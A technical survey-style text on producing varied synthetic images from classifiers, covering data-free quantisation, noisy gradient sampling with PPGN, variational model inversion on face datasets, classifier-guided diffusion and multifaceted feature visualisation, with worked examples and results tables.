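Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Diversifying Sample Generation for Accurate Data-Free Quantization*, found that synthetic images can match a network's stored batch statistics too closely. Quantisation stores a network's weights and activations with fewer bits, and sample images help set the range of values those bits must cover. An earlier method, ZeroQ, synthesises these images by matching the batch statistics. Zhang and colleagues plotted the mean and standard deviation of one channel for each of 256 images. The ZeroQ images clustered around the stored values, so each one roughly matched the statistics by itself, while real photographs were much more scattered.

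Their first change gives the statistics some slack. For each layer, the loss becomes

‖max(|μ̃ − μ| − δ, 0)‖² + ‖max(|σ̃ − σ| − γ, 0)‖²,

where μ̃ and σ̃ are the synthetic mean and standard deviation, μ and σ are the stored ones, and δ and γ are the permitted gaps. To choose the gaps without real data, they pass 1,024 images of Gaussian noise through the network and take the 90th percentile of the deviations. Their second change gives each image extra weight on a different layer, so that the images no longer share exactly the same objective.

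They tested both changes on a ResNet-18 with 4-bit weights and activations. At full precision, the network was 71.47% accurate on ImageNet.

| Images used for quantisation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ZeroQ | 26.04% |
| ZeroQ with a different layer emphasised for each image | 27.12% |
| ZeroQ with slack | 33.39% |
| Both changes | 34.53% |
| Real images | 31.86% |

Slack, the permitted gap from the stored statistics, accounted for most of the gain. Accuracy mostly rose as the percentile used to set this gap increased from 0 to 90, then fell sharply at 100, where outliers made the gap too wide. Some deviation from the stored statistics therefore helps, but too much removes the information they provide.

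These accuracies depend on the quantiser as well as the images, so they are not diversity scores. The synthetic images gave higher accuracy than real ones with a simple quantiser that sets its range from the largest and smallest values, but real images led by 42.83% to 38.76% when a percentile set the range. With a third quantiser, which minimises the squared error, the relaxed images were only 0.61 points better than ZeroQ's. The images in the ablation also had no target class, so the results cannot show whether slack recovers the facets of a class.

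In the channel example, suppose the constraint applies to each image separately. An image with only facades has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0, so it is permitted only if both gaps are at least 1. With a gap of 0.2 for the mean and a sufficient gap for the standard deviation, the share of facade in an image can vary between 40% and 60%. This slack allows images to differ, but the loss does not reward differences, so ten identical collages still have a loss of zero. A follow-up, *Diverse Sample Generation* (2021), therefore added a step that reduces the correlation between samples. Contrastive losses also act directly on the differences between images.

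## Sampling from a distribution instead of seeking a maximum

The priors in the previous section change which images score well, but a search that only increases the score still ends at a maximum. Drawing images at random from the class-conditional distribution p(x|y) would instead produce each kind of image about as often as it occurs among real images of the class, without a diversity term. In the earlier example, where 70% of a class lies around 3 and 30% around −3, ten draws would on average include seven from the larger facet and three from the smaller, with the natural variation around each.

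A classifier and a model of plausible images are not enough to sample from p(x|y) directly, so all the methods here are approximations. They add noise to gradient ascent, fit a distribution over latent codes, or steer a diffusion model with the classifier's gradient.

### Adding noise to gradient ascent

The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm samples from a distribution p(x). It moves the current point by a small random amount and keeps the new point if it is more probable. If the new point is less probable, the algorithm keeps it with probability p(new)/p(old). Over a long run, the time the algorithm spends in each region is proportional to that region's probability.

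Random steps explore slowly, so the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm adds a push uphill:

x_{t+1} = x_t + (σ²/2) · ∇log p(x_t) + N(0, σ²),

where N(0, σ²) is fresh Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every coordinate. With very small steps, almost every new point would pass the acceptance test, so one can leave the test out. *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, by Nguyen and colleagues, uses this simplified version.

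To sample from a chosen class, one replaces p(x) with p(x|y). By Bayes' rule, the gradient then has one part for the prior and one for the class. Giving each part its own multiplier leads to

x_{t+1} = x_t + ε₁ · ∂log p(x_t)/∂x_t + ε₂ · ∂log p(y|x_t)/∂x_t + N(0, ε₃²).

Here ε₁ controls the step towards images that are plausible for any class, ε₂ the step towards higher confidence in the chosen class, and ε₃ the noise. Plain activation maximisation of the log-probability sets (ε₁, ε₂, ε₃) to (0, 1, 0). Adding a squared-norm penalty changes this to (λ, 1, 0), because the penalty is equivalent to a Gaussian prior centred on zero. Neither setting adds noise, so different images can only come from different starting points.

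A normal target distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 shows the effect of the noise. The gradient of its log-density is −x, so with a multiplier of 0.005 each update gives 0.995x plus noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the samples have a long-run variance of 1.00, which matches the target. If it has a standard deviation of 0.01, their variance is only 0.01, and with no noise every run converges to zero.

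More generally, a gradient multiplier of ε and noise of ε₃ give samples from roughly p(x) raised to the power 2ε/ε₃². The power is 1 in the first case and 100 in the second, and powers above 1 exaggerate the peaks. Nguyen and colleagues set the multipliers separately because this worked better in practice, but the samples are then no longer guaranteed to follow p(x|y).

### DGN-AM and the influence of its generator

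The latent-code search that Nguyen and colleagues introduced earlier in 2016 is called DGN-AM (deep generator network activation maximisation). In this scheme, it is the setting (λ, 1, 0), applied to codes instead of pixels. It has no noise, and its Gaussian prior on the codes has a single peak, so unsurprisingly its cardoon images resembled the nine training photographs with the highest activation.

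The generator might also have caused the repetition by drawing every object in a standard way. To test how much the generator determines the results, Nguyen and colleagues trained three classifiers on 2,000 classes each, 1,000 of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 1,000 of altered copies. For the first classifier they cut each copy into quarters and shuffled the pieces, for the second they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the copies. They used the same generator with all three, and the images for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out detail, respectively. The classifier therefore has considerable influence over the result, even on features absent from the generator's training data.

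A second experiment concerned classes whose generated images lacked a clear object, such as dogs that appeared as patches of fur. For each of five classes, including "school bus" and "tabby cat", the researchers moved all the photographs with a standard view of the whole object into a new class and retrained the classifier. These views had made up only 2% to 18% of each original class. The images generated for the new classes showed entire buses and standing terriers, while those for the remaining photographs were still unclear. Standard views made up 31% of the photographs of table lamps, a class for which DGN-AM had already produced a clear image. Judging by eye, DGN-AM seems to produce the kind of view that dominates a class, and a rare view may appear only once it has its own class.

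Codes from convolutional layers often produced images with many copies of the same fragment, whereas codes from a fully connected layer produced more coherent images. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that each number in a convolutional code controls only a small area, so the search cannot easily control whether the image contains one robin or four.

### A learned prior with almost no noise

Nguyen and colleagues then replaced the Gaussian prior with learned ones and called the resulting methods PPGNs. They compared how quickly a chain of successive samples moved between different images of a class, which statisticians call mixing. In the best versions, the prior consists of the generator G and the encoder E, the network that turns images into codes. A code h becomes an image G(h) and then a code again, and the prior step is

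ε₁ · (E(G(h)) − h).

It moves the code towards one that changes little on this round trip.

| Method | Prior | (ε₁, ε₂, ε₃) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPGN-x | Denoiser for pixels | (1, 10⁵, 25.6) | Blurry images that barely change over hundreds of steps |
| DGN-AM | No learned prior on codes | (0, 1, 10⁻¹⁷) | Good images, but the same one after many steps |
| PPGN-h | Separate denoiser for codes | (10⁻⁵, 1, 10⁻⁵) | Similar to DGN-AM |
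| Joint PPGN-h | Generator and encoder, trained with noise | (10⁻⁵, 1, same noise as in training) | Slightly faster mixing than the noiseless version, but worse images |
| Noiseless joint PPGN-h | Generator and encoder, trained without noise | (10⁻⁵, 1, 10⁻¹⁷) | Best images, with much more variety than DGN-AM |

The researchers credit the learned prior for the faster mixing, and their results suggest that the noise, which is what separates sampling from maximisation, is not responsible for the variety. The best version used noise of only 10⁻¹⁷, as did DGN-AM in this comparison, and more noise often made the images worse without making the chain mix faster. When the researchers removed the learned prior from the best version by setting ε₁ to zero, the chain stopped moving between images.

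The arithmetic supports them. Typical entries in these codes are around 10, and adding 10⁻¹⁷ to 10 in ordinary floating point leaves it unchanged. The noise could change only entries very close to zero. By the formula above, ε₂ = 1 and ε₃ = 10⁻¹⁷ would also raise the class probability to a power of 2 × 10³⁴, which effectively maximises it. Noise may still help if the prior has learned to handle it, as the slightly faster mixing of the joint version suggests.

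It is less clear why the chain keeps moving. Small steps along the gradient of a fixed objective would normally settle at a peak. However, a denoiser approximates the gradient of a log-density only if it was trained on noisy inputs, and the best version was not. Its prior step may not be the gradient of any function, so it could keep changing the code. The samples do vary, but their proportions may not match p(x|y).

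The samples also depend on the strength of the prior, ε₁. With a small ε₁, the chain moved from one planetarium to another, but with a large one, the prior overrode the class and the chain produced generic images.

Nguyen and colleagues measured variety within classes with MS-SSIM, where lower scores mean more diversity. Real ImageNet photographs averaged 0.10 and PPGN images 0.23. In 829 of 1,000 classes, the PPGN images were more varied than real images of ImageNet's least varied class. Images from an earlier class-conditional GAN, AC-GAN, exceeded that level of variety in 847 classes at a lower resolution, compared with 770 for PPGN images reduced to the same size. But the Inception network recognised only 10.1% of the AC-GAN images, against 54.8% of the reduced PPGN images, so much of AC-GAN's variety may come from images that do not resemble their class.

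This measurement did not include DGN-AM, PPGN's predecessor, so the claim that PPGN is more diverse rests on comparing samples by eye, though the difference is often large. For "volcano", PPGN produced dormant and erupting volcanoes, with one peak or two, above forests or glaciers and at different times of day.

### Facets that a slow chain never reaches

A sampler with the correct long-run distribution can still miss facets if it stops too early. In the two-facet example, the density at the bottom of the valley is about 1/70 of the density at the higher peak, and a chain has to take a series of unlikely steps to cross the valley.

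With noise of 0.1 per step, a chain at the centre of the larger facet takes about 45,000 steps on average to reach the centre of the smaller one, and about 19,000 steps to return. The difference between these times eventually produces the 70 to 30 split. A chain of 200 steps, the length Nguyen and colleagues used in their evaluation, would almost always stay in the facet where it began. If the facets lay at 6 and −6 instead, crossing from the larger to the smaller would take about 14 billion steps.

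Running many short chains from different starting points avoids the long wait, but how many chains end in each facet then depends on the starting points and the basins of attraction, as in plain gradient ascent. Searching latent codes can help because a small change in the code may change an image's whole composition. This was one reason for moving the sampler from pixels to codes, and PPGN-x, the pixel version, did mix slowly. Successive images in a chain still tend to be similar, so a thousand samples from one chain may contain far fewer distinct images.

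### Fitting a distribution of latent codes

Wang and colleagues fit a distribution q to the class instead of moving a single image around. They want q to be close to p(x|y), and measure the gap with a KL divergence:

KL(q ‖ p(x|y)) = E_q[log q(x) − log p(x|y)].

Substituting Bayes' rule for log p(x|y) gives

KL(q ‖ p(x|y)) = E_q[−log p(y|x)] + KL(q ‖ p(x)) + log p(y).

The first term is the average class loss of images drawn from q. The second measures how far q strays from the prior, and the third is a constant. Since the true prior of a private dataset is unknown, they train a GAN on similar public images and let q be a distribution of its latent codes. They also add a weight γ, which makes the loss

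L(q) = E_q[−log p(y|G(z))] + γ · KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)).

The divergence has two parts:

KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) = −H(q) − E_q[log p(z)].

H(q) is the entropy of q, which grows as the codes spread out, and the other part favours codes that are likely under the prior. The entropy term removes the main cause of repetition in activation maximisation, which is that the objective scores each image separately. If q shrank to a single code, its entropy would fall without limit, and the loss would become infinite for any γ above zero. Wang and colleagues argue that an earlier attack by Chen and colleagues, which fitted a Gaussian distribution without an entropy term, would in theory collapse to a point.

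Suppose the code is a single number with a prior of mean 0 and variance 1, and the classifier's probability is proportional to exp(−(z − 2)²/2), a bell curve of variance 1 around z = 2. If q has mean m and variance v, the loss is, up to a constant,

((m − 2)² + v)/2 + γ(m² + v − log v)/2.

The term −γ(log v)/2 favors a larger variance. Setting the derivatives to zero gives m = 2/(1 + γ) and v = γ/(1 + γ). Setting γ = 1 gives the exact Bayesian posterior, with mean 1 and variance 0.5. At γ = 0.1, the mean is 1.82 and the variance is 0.091. As γ approaches zero, so does the variance, and q shrinks to the code with the highest class probability. In general, the best q is proportional to p(z) · p(y|G(z))^(1/γ), so a small γ has the same effect as a high power in the Langevin example.

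### The results on faces

Wang and colleagues tested the method on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. The target classifier had learned to recognise the 1,000 people with the most photographs, and the generators were trained on photographs of the other 9,177 people. Wang and colleagues used a separate face recogniser, 97% accurate on unseen photographs, to check whether each synthetic image showed the right person, and computed recall, coverage and precision separately for each person.

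They compared two generators, the older DCGAN and StyleGAN, which can take a different code at each of its ten layers. For q, they tried a Gaussian distribution and a flow, which is an invertible network that reshapes Gaussian noise into a more complicated distribution. The baseline, Generative MI, optimises one code at a time.

| Method | γ | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
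| Generative MI | none | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.83 |
| DCGAN, Gaussian | 0 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.79 |
| DCGAN, flow | 0 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| DCGAN, flow | 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| DCGAN, flow | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| StyleGAN, Gaussian | 0 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| StyleGAN, Gaussian | 0.001 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| StyleGAN, Gaussian | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.98 |
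| StyleGAN, flow | 0 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| StyleGAN, flow | 0.001 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| StyleGAN, flow | 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.98 |

Raising γ from 0 to 0.1 increased recall in all three settings where the researchers varied γ. With StyleGAN and a Gaussian, recall rose from 0.22 to 0.42, but accuracy fell from 0.57 to 0.23, which means the face recogniser classified most of the images as someone other than the target.

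Some of the added recall is therefore probably not variety within the class. Precision fell only from 0.87 to 0.82 while accuracy fell by more than half, so the Inception features used to compute precision and recall seem to separate faces from poor images much better than they separate one person from another. A varied set of similar-looking strangers could then raise recall. Generative MI's results are consistent with this, with a recall of 0.21 but an accuracy of only 7%.

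The increase from 0 to 0.001 is more convincing because accuracy hardly changed. With DCGAN and a flow, coverage rose from 0.37 to 0.67, while accuracy rose from 0.33 to 0.37, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in the two accuracy figures.

### Why StyleGAN kept variety without an entropy reward

In theory, q should shrink to a point at γ = 0. The DCGAN flow came close, with a recall of 0.00, but StyleGAN with a Gaussian still had a recall of 0.22 and a coverage of 0.98.

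Wang and colleagues conjecture that StyleGAN has a better trade-off between accuracy and diversity because its layers separate different aspects of an image. The early layers mostly control the features of the face, and the later ones mostly control lighting and shading. After fitting, the distribution q had generally moved further from the prior in the early layers and kept more entropy in the later ones.

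This would also explain the results at γ = 0. A loss that contains only the classifier's error does not reward spreading the codes, but it also does not penalize spread in directions that don't affect the classifier's output. If lighting has its own code and barely affects the predicted identity, the initial spread of lighting remains. In DCGAN, one code determines the whole image, so changing the lighting may also change the face, and the class loss then narrows the variation in lighting as well. Similarly, in the two-pixel classifier without a penalty, the pixel that didn't affect the output kept its starting value.

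The experiment does not isolate this cause, because StyleGAN also produces better images than DCGAN. This kind of variety would also be mostly in lighting and background, which may not be much use to someone who wants to see different facets of the class.

The form of q also affects diversity. At γ = 0, a flow gave lower recall than a Gaussian with both generators. The contrast was sharper on chest X-rays with eight disease classes. With StyleGAN, switching from a Gaussian to a flow raised accuracy from 0.54 to 0.69 but cut recall from 0.32 to 0.05. A flow can fit more complicated distributions, including varied ones, but this flexibility apparently also lets it concentrate more tightly on codes that score highly under the classifier.

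### Why the KL divergence can leave out a facet

The entropy term prevents q from shrinking to a point, but q can still leave out a whole facet. The divergence averages over samples from q, so it penalizes q heavily for placing samples where real images are rare, and much less for placing none where they are common. KL(q ‖ p) is the reverse KL divergence, and KL(p ‖ q), which averages over real data, is the forward KL divergence.

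The table compares three normal distributions as approximations of the two-facet class. The wide one has the same mean and variance as the whole class.

| Approximation | Reverse KL(q ‖ p) | Forward KL(p ‖ q) |
|---|---|---|
| Larger facet only | 0.36 | 4.79 |
| Smaller facet only | 1.20 | 11.99 |
| Wide curve over both facets | 0.95 | 0.47 |

Of these three approximations, the reverse divergence is lowest for the one that misses 30% of the class, at only −log 0.7, or about 0.36. The forward divergence is lowest for the wide curve, which covers the whole class but puts many samples in the valley, where the class has almost no members.

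A flow could represent both facets and bring the reverse divergence close to zero. But training uses samples drawn from q, so if q initially produces almost no samples near the smaller facet, they provide almost no information about that facet. Minimising the forward divergence would avoid this, but it requires real examples of the class, which model inversion lacks.

*Rethinking Model Inversion Attacks With Patch-Wise Reconstruction* (Jang, Lyu and Yang, 2023) replaces the KL divergence with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, partly because the latter treats the two distributions symmetrically. But symmetry does not guarantee coverage. In the two-facet example, covering only the larger facet gives a Jensen-Shannon divergence of about 0.12, out of a maximum of log 2, or 0.69. Nguyen and colleagues say that using this divergence is part of the reason GANs miss modes.

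The samples are also limited by what the generator can draw. If it cannot draw cinema interiors, no distribution over its codes will include them. Jang and colleagues give the example of earlier attacks that targeted handwritten digits with generators trained on letters. Some digits resemble letters, as 0 resembles O and 5 resembles S, but the attacks often failed on digits that do not. Jang and colleagues instead require only small patches of the image to resemble the public data, so pieces of Korean characters can form Latin letters. They report that accuracy improved by 5 percentage points over existing methods.

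### Steering a diffusion model with a classifier

A diffusion model starts from pure noise and adds a little fresh noise at most of its denoising steps. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, used a classifier's gradient to direct this process towards a chosen class, a method called classifier guidance. It works as follows:

1. The diffusion model looks at the current noisy image and gives a normal distribution for the next, slightly cleaner one, with mean μ and covariance Σ.
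2. The classifier computes g, the gradient of log p(y|x) at μ.
3. The sampler shifts the mean to μ + Σg and draws the next image from the shifted distribution.
4. The process repeats until no noise is left.

The shift follows from Bayes' rule. Close to μ, log p(y|x) is approximately a constant plus (x − μ)g. In one dimension, adding this to the log-density of the diffusion step and completing the square gives

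−(x − μ)²/(2σ²) + (x − μ)g = −(x − μ − σ²g)²/(2σ²) + constant.

The result is a normal distribution with the same variance and a mean that has moved by σ²g.

The sampler starts each image from new noise, so it does not have to move from a finished image in one facet to one in another. At high noise levels, there may be no valley between the facets. In the two-facet example, adding noise with a standard deviation of 3 merges the two peaks into one, and they separate again only as the noise declines. Sampling this way largely avoids the slow mixing of a Langevin chain.

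Two requirements limit the method's use for inspecting an existing classifier. The diffusion model needs real training images, and the guiding classifier has to recognise images at every noise level. Dhariwal and Nichol trained their classifiers on noisy images for this purpose, so their samples reflect what those classifiers learned.

### Guidance scales and the loss of recall

With a diffusion model trained without class labels, the shift Σg was too weak. The classifier gave the finished images a probability of about 50% for the chosen class, but they did not look like that class. Dhariwal and Nichol therefore multiplied the gradient by a guidance scale s, which changes the mean to μ + sΣg. With s = 10, the probabilities rose to nearly 100% and the images matched the class much better.

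A scale above 1 sharpens the class term because

s · ∇log p(y|x) = ∇log p(y|x)^s.

Suppose a classifier assigns "cinema" a probability of 0.9 for facades and 0.6 for interiors, and both are equally common under the prior. At a guidance scale of 1, facades make up 60% of the samples. At a scale of 10, the ratio of facades to interiors rises from 1.5 to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and facades make up 98%. The guidance scale therefore plays roughly the same role as 1/γ in variational model inversion. The two differ because the guiding classifier is applied to noisy images during sampling, and sharpening its predictions for these is not the same as sharpening them for finished images.

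Dhariwal and Nichol measured the effect on ImageNet at a resolution of 256 by 256 pixels.

| Diffusion model | Guidance scale | Precision | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without class labels | none | 0.61 | 0.63 | 26.21 |
| Trained without class labels | 1 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 33.03 |
| Trained without class labels | 10 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 12.00 |
| Trained with class labels | none | 0.69 | 0.63 | 10.94 |
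| Trained with class labels | 1 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 4.59 |
| Trained with class labels | 10 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 9.11 |

A guidance scale of 1 reduced recall only for the model trained with labels. This makes sense because that model already samples from p(x|y), which includes one factor of p(y|x). Guidance with a scale of 1 squares that factor, so the class term is already too sharp.

FID only partly reflects this loss. The lowest FID in the table, 4.59, comes from a setting where recall fell from 0.63 to 0.52, because the gain in precision outweighed the drop in recall. The figures also compare samples with the whole ImageNet training set, so they do not show which classes lost variety or whether entire facets disappeared.

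Guided diffusion still compares well with a GAN. BigGAN-deep had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.28 at the same resolution. With a guidance scale of 1, the labelled diffusion model produced several kinds of image that were missing from BigGAN-deep's samples, such as close-ups of ostrich heads, single flamingos and a tench (a freshwater fish) with no one holding it. But Dhariwal and Nichol found that guidance lost its advantage at the highest levels of precision.

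A better classifier gradient improves the trade-off only slightly. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) compares an ordinary guiding classifier with an adversarially trained one. As the guidance scale rose from 0 to 4, recall fell from 0.65 to 0.37 with the ordinary classifier and to 0.39 with the robust one, while precision rose from 0.70 to 0.86 and 0.89. The robust classifier did at least as well on both measures at every scale, but diversity still fell almost as much, which suggests that most of the loss comes from the sharpening itself.

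Guiding only part of the process can preserve more variety. When Dhariwal and Nichol generated images of 512 by 512 pixels with guidance at full resolution, recall was 0.42 and precision was 0.87. When they instead guided a small model at 128 by 128 pixels and enlarged the results with a second, unguided diffusion model, recall rose to 0.53 and precision fell only to 0.84.

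## Showing the different facets of one neuron or class

Feature visualisation should show every facet, but sampling exactly from p(x|y) would rarely produce the rare ones. Sampling methods such as PPGN, which also works on hidden neurons, can still be used. Most of the methods below instead use activation maximisation, and either steer separate runs towards different facets or optimise several images together with an objective that rewards differences between them.

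### Switching off part of the network

Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, made an early attempt to show the different facets of a class, using an ImageNet classifier whose last three layers are fully connected. Each hidden unit outputs zero unless its input is positive, so every image switches some units on and leaves the rest off. They clustered the last hidden layer's features for images of one class. For each cluster, they noted which units were active and ran activation maximisation with only those units switched on.

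Suppose the cinema logit is f + g, where f comes from a unit that responds to facades and g from a unit that responds to rows of seats. Following the ordinary gradient raises both, so the image may contain pieces of each. If we switch g off, only a facade can raise the score.

For classes such as "orange" and "pool table", the resulting images differed in scale, angle, colour and content. In a small test, random masks that switched off half the units affected the style of the object more than the random starting image did. This agrees with the other evidence that restarts tend to stay within one facet. However, because the mask changes the network, each image maximises only part of the class score. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the method also showed only two facets per class.

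### Multifaceted feature visualisation

In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen and colleagues left the network and the objective alone and changed the starting image. For a class output, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Pass the roughly 1,300 training images of the class through the network and record the last hidden layer, which gives a code of 4,096 numbers per image.
2. Reduce each code to 50 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the codes vary most.
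3. Use t-SNE, a method that places similar codes close together, to arrange the images on a two-dimensional map.
4. Divide the map into ten clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of ten centres and moves the centres until they settle.
5. For each cluster, average the 15 images nearest the centre, pixel by pixel.
6. Run activation maximisation from each of the ten blurry averages.

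For a hidden neuron, the algorithm starts with the 1,000 images that activate it most strongly, out of 50,000 in the validation set.

The one-dimensional example with facets at 3 and −3 shows why such starts help. The average of 15 random members of the smaller facet lies near −3, with a standard deviation of 1/√15, or about 0.26. The boundary between the basins is at −0.16, about 11 standard deviations away, so practically every run from such an average ends at the smaller facet, whereas runs from random noise around zero almost never did.

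Each cluster produces one image, regardless of how many photographs it contains. The user must also choose the number of clusters. If the user chooses ten and a class has only two facets, k-means will still divide the class into ten clusters, and several images will probably repeat. Nguyen and colleagues leave open how to find the true number of facets.

For "bell pepper", the algorithm produced images of a single red pepper on a white background, groups of red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant and on a cutting board. For the cinema class, it produced a facade by day, one at night, and an interior with rows of seats and a stage. The images for "grocery store" included rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and the shopfront seen from the car park.

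The network did not always assign these images to the target class. It labelled one grocery store image "custard apple" and another "fig", with "grocery store" in second place. Raising one logit can also raise another, as with the hartebeest and the impala. Nguyen and colleagues expect that a search without regularisation would have put "grocery store" first.

These images are arguably successes, because many training photographs of grocery stores show little except fruit. But a class accuracy measure would count them as errors, and keeping only confidently classified images would remove a real facet.

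### How much the starting image decides

If a run starts from the average of 15 photographs of facades and ends with a facade, the result may reflect the photographs more than the network. The starting image does supply some of the content. When Nguyen and colleagues visualised "milk can" with centre-biased regularisation but without an average image, they got a can with no setting. When they started from an average image with a blurred brown surface, they got a can on a table.

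This complicates their conclusion that classifiers learn the global structure and context of objects, and not merely a few distinctive details. The table is weak evidence for that conclusion because its colour and position were already in the starting image.

But the search changes the content of the average images as well as sharpening them. The milk can and a cheeseburger came out smaller than their outlines in the averages, and the number of ostriches changed. Some starting images led to a different facet. The stuffed peppers, for example, turned into whole ones.

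The best evidence against the objection comes from runs whose starting images do not show the target class. The validation set has only about 50 ostriches, so about 950 of the 1,000 images that most strongly activate the "ostrich" output must show other things. One cluster of these images consisted of other birds, and another mostly of wild dogs, cows and giraffes. Runs that started from the average of either cluster still produced ostriches. The starting image therefore seems to select among patterns that already raise the class score, and seems unable to impose an unrelated object.

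The starting image mattered less for some hidden neurons. For one neuron, optimisation turned both a photocopier and a truck into a yellow dog. Nguyen and colleagues tried to preserve the differences between starting images by penalising departures from the average image's hidden code, but this brought no improvement in early experiments.

They did not measure how varied the ten results were compared with the ten averages, so it is hard to say how much variety the search kept, added or removed. The algorithm does not need the training images, since any large collection of natural images can provide the clusters, but a facet missing from the collection will have no starting image of its own.

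### Rewarding images for being different

*Feature Visualization* judges that the approach with clustered starts had limited success, and proposes a diversity term instead. The search optimises several images at once and compares their internal features. If A_i(u, v) is the response of channel i at position (u, v) in some layer, the Gram matrix of an image has the entries

G_ij = Σ_{u,v} A_i(u, v) · A_j(u, v).

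An entry is large if two channels respond strongly at the same positions. The diversity term for the whole set is

−Σ_a Σ_{b≠a} cos(G_a, G_b),

where cos is the cosine similarity of two Gram matrices written out as lists of numbers. The search maximises this term together with the usual objective. The gradient for one image now depends on all the others, which removes the first premise of the argument for repetition, that the objective scores each image separately.

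The Gram matrix G sums over positions, so it doesn't record where a pattern is. Suppose a layer has two positions and two channels, one for stripes and one for red. If an image has red stripes on the left, both channels respond with 1 on the left and 0 on the right, and all four entries of G are 1. Moving the red stripes to the right gives the same matrix, so the similarity is 1 and the diversity term doesn't reward the move. If the stripes are on the left and the red is on the right, G has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the similarity to the first image is about 0.71. The term therefore rewards new combinations of features, whereas MS-SSIM would also count a shifted copy as different.

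*Feature Visualization* applies the diversity term to single channels of GoogLeNet (Inception V1), an ImageNet classifier. The ordinary visualisation of one channel showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the channel responds to the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves. Fur texture was a better description, and photographs that activated the channel broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour like dog fur.

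In a later layer, the term showed that one channel responds to several kinds of ball. Images generated for another channel contained cats and foxes, but also car bodies.

The same article warns that the diversity term can introduce unrelated artefacts, such as eyes, and make images differ in unnatural ways. The diverse images did not separate footballs from golf balls as clearly as one might want. Clustering real photographs can split facets more naturally. These results are examples, and the article does not measure how often the term finds a missing facet.

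The two-facet example shows both the benefit and the problem of rewarding distance. Suppose two points start slightly to either side of 3, and the objective adds a reward of λ times the distance between them. With λ = 1, they settle at 2 and 4, which are different but both in the larger facet. With λ = 3, one point crosses the valley, and they settle at 6 and −6. Both facets appear, but each point is three standard deviations from the centre of its facet, where real members are very rare. Continuing the ascent without the reward would bring the points back to 3 and −3.

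### Units with one peak and many good images

A diversity term therefore needs a sensible weight. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, chose it by watching the unit's response. For a set of images x₁ to x_n, they maximised

Σ_i a(x_i) + α Σ_i log P(x_i) + λ · min_{i≠j} d(x_i, x_j),

where a is the response of the unit, P is a learned model of natural images, and d is the distance between two images in the features of the preceding layer. They repeated the search with λ doubling from 0.02 to 20.48 and kept the largest value at which the average response stayed above 90% of the maximum.

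Their motivation comes from the visual cortex. A simple cell responds to stripes of a certain width and direction, but only if the bright stripes fall in the right places. A complex cell responds wherever the bright stripes fall, a property called phase invariance. In a realistic model of a complex cell, the response stays above 80% of its maximum at every position, but it is still slightly stronger at one position than at the others.

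Activation maximisation produces one patch of stripes for either cell, so it misses the main difference between them. With no diversity term, four of six runs on the model complex cell ended at the highest peak. With a well-chosen λ, the six images spread evenly over all positions. (Cadena and colleagues used a threshold of 80% for this model.) So when restarts agree, as they did in Erhan and colleagues' 2009 experiments, the unit may still respond almost as strongly to very different images.

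They reward the smallest distance in the set because the average distance can be large even when the set contains duplicates. For example, the possible positions of the stripes form a circle. If the circle has radius 1, six evenly spaced points have an average squared distance of 2.4, and so do three copies of one point plus three copies of the opposite point. The smallest distance is 1 for the evenly spaced points and 0 for the copies.

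Cadena and colleagues then applied the method to VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier. In one early layer with 256 channels, the diversity term raised the smallest distance between images by a factor of 2 to 100, while the average response fell by no more than 10%. In a network with the same structure but random weights, images could vary much less while keeping the response high, so training must have produced most of this flexibility. The factor of 100 may exaggerate the gain, because the ratio can become very large if restarts without the term gave nearly identical images.

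Some units responded to a texture, such as a dark grid, regardless of its position and rotation. Others responded to a shape in a fixed place, such as a circular pattern in the lower half of the patch, even when its colour and size changed. The method found far fewer texture units in the early layers of ResNet-50, although both networks had learned the same task.

These experiments targeted a unit at one position, whereas *Feature Visualization* mostly maximised a whole channel, which applies the same unit at every position in the image. Cadena and colleagues show that maximising a channel can hide a unit's preference for a shape. One unit responded to a circular pattern with rays pointing to the lower left, but the image that maximised its response at all positions looked like a field of slanted edges. Maximising a channel instead of a single unit can therefore remove a facet even before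 a diversity term is added.

### One idea or several

The facets of a class output belong together because people gave them the same label. For example, ImageNet labels both cinema facades and cinema seats as cinemas, though they look nothing alike. The things a hidden neuron responds to have no shared label, so a varied set of images may show several facets of one idea or several unrelated ideas. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated ideas polysemantic, and the channel for cats, foxes and cars is probably one.

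The two can be difficult to tell apart. Nguyen and colleagues found a neuron that responds to turtles, scuba divers, sharks and whales, and suggested that it might detect "something underwater". But it also responded strongly to metal bells, human faces and trucks. The neuron may combine unrelated concepts, or it may respond to the round, vaguely goggle-like outlines that appear in most of these pictures. Impure clusters could also have produced the mixture.

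They used two methods that highlight the pixels responsible for a response, but neither settled the question. A diversity score would not settle it either, because it would be high in both cases. One could test the goggles explanation by removing the round outlines from photographs and checking whether the response falls. The dog-head channel is an easier case because fur texture explains the whole set, including the spoon.

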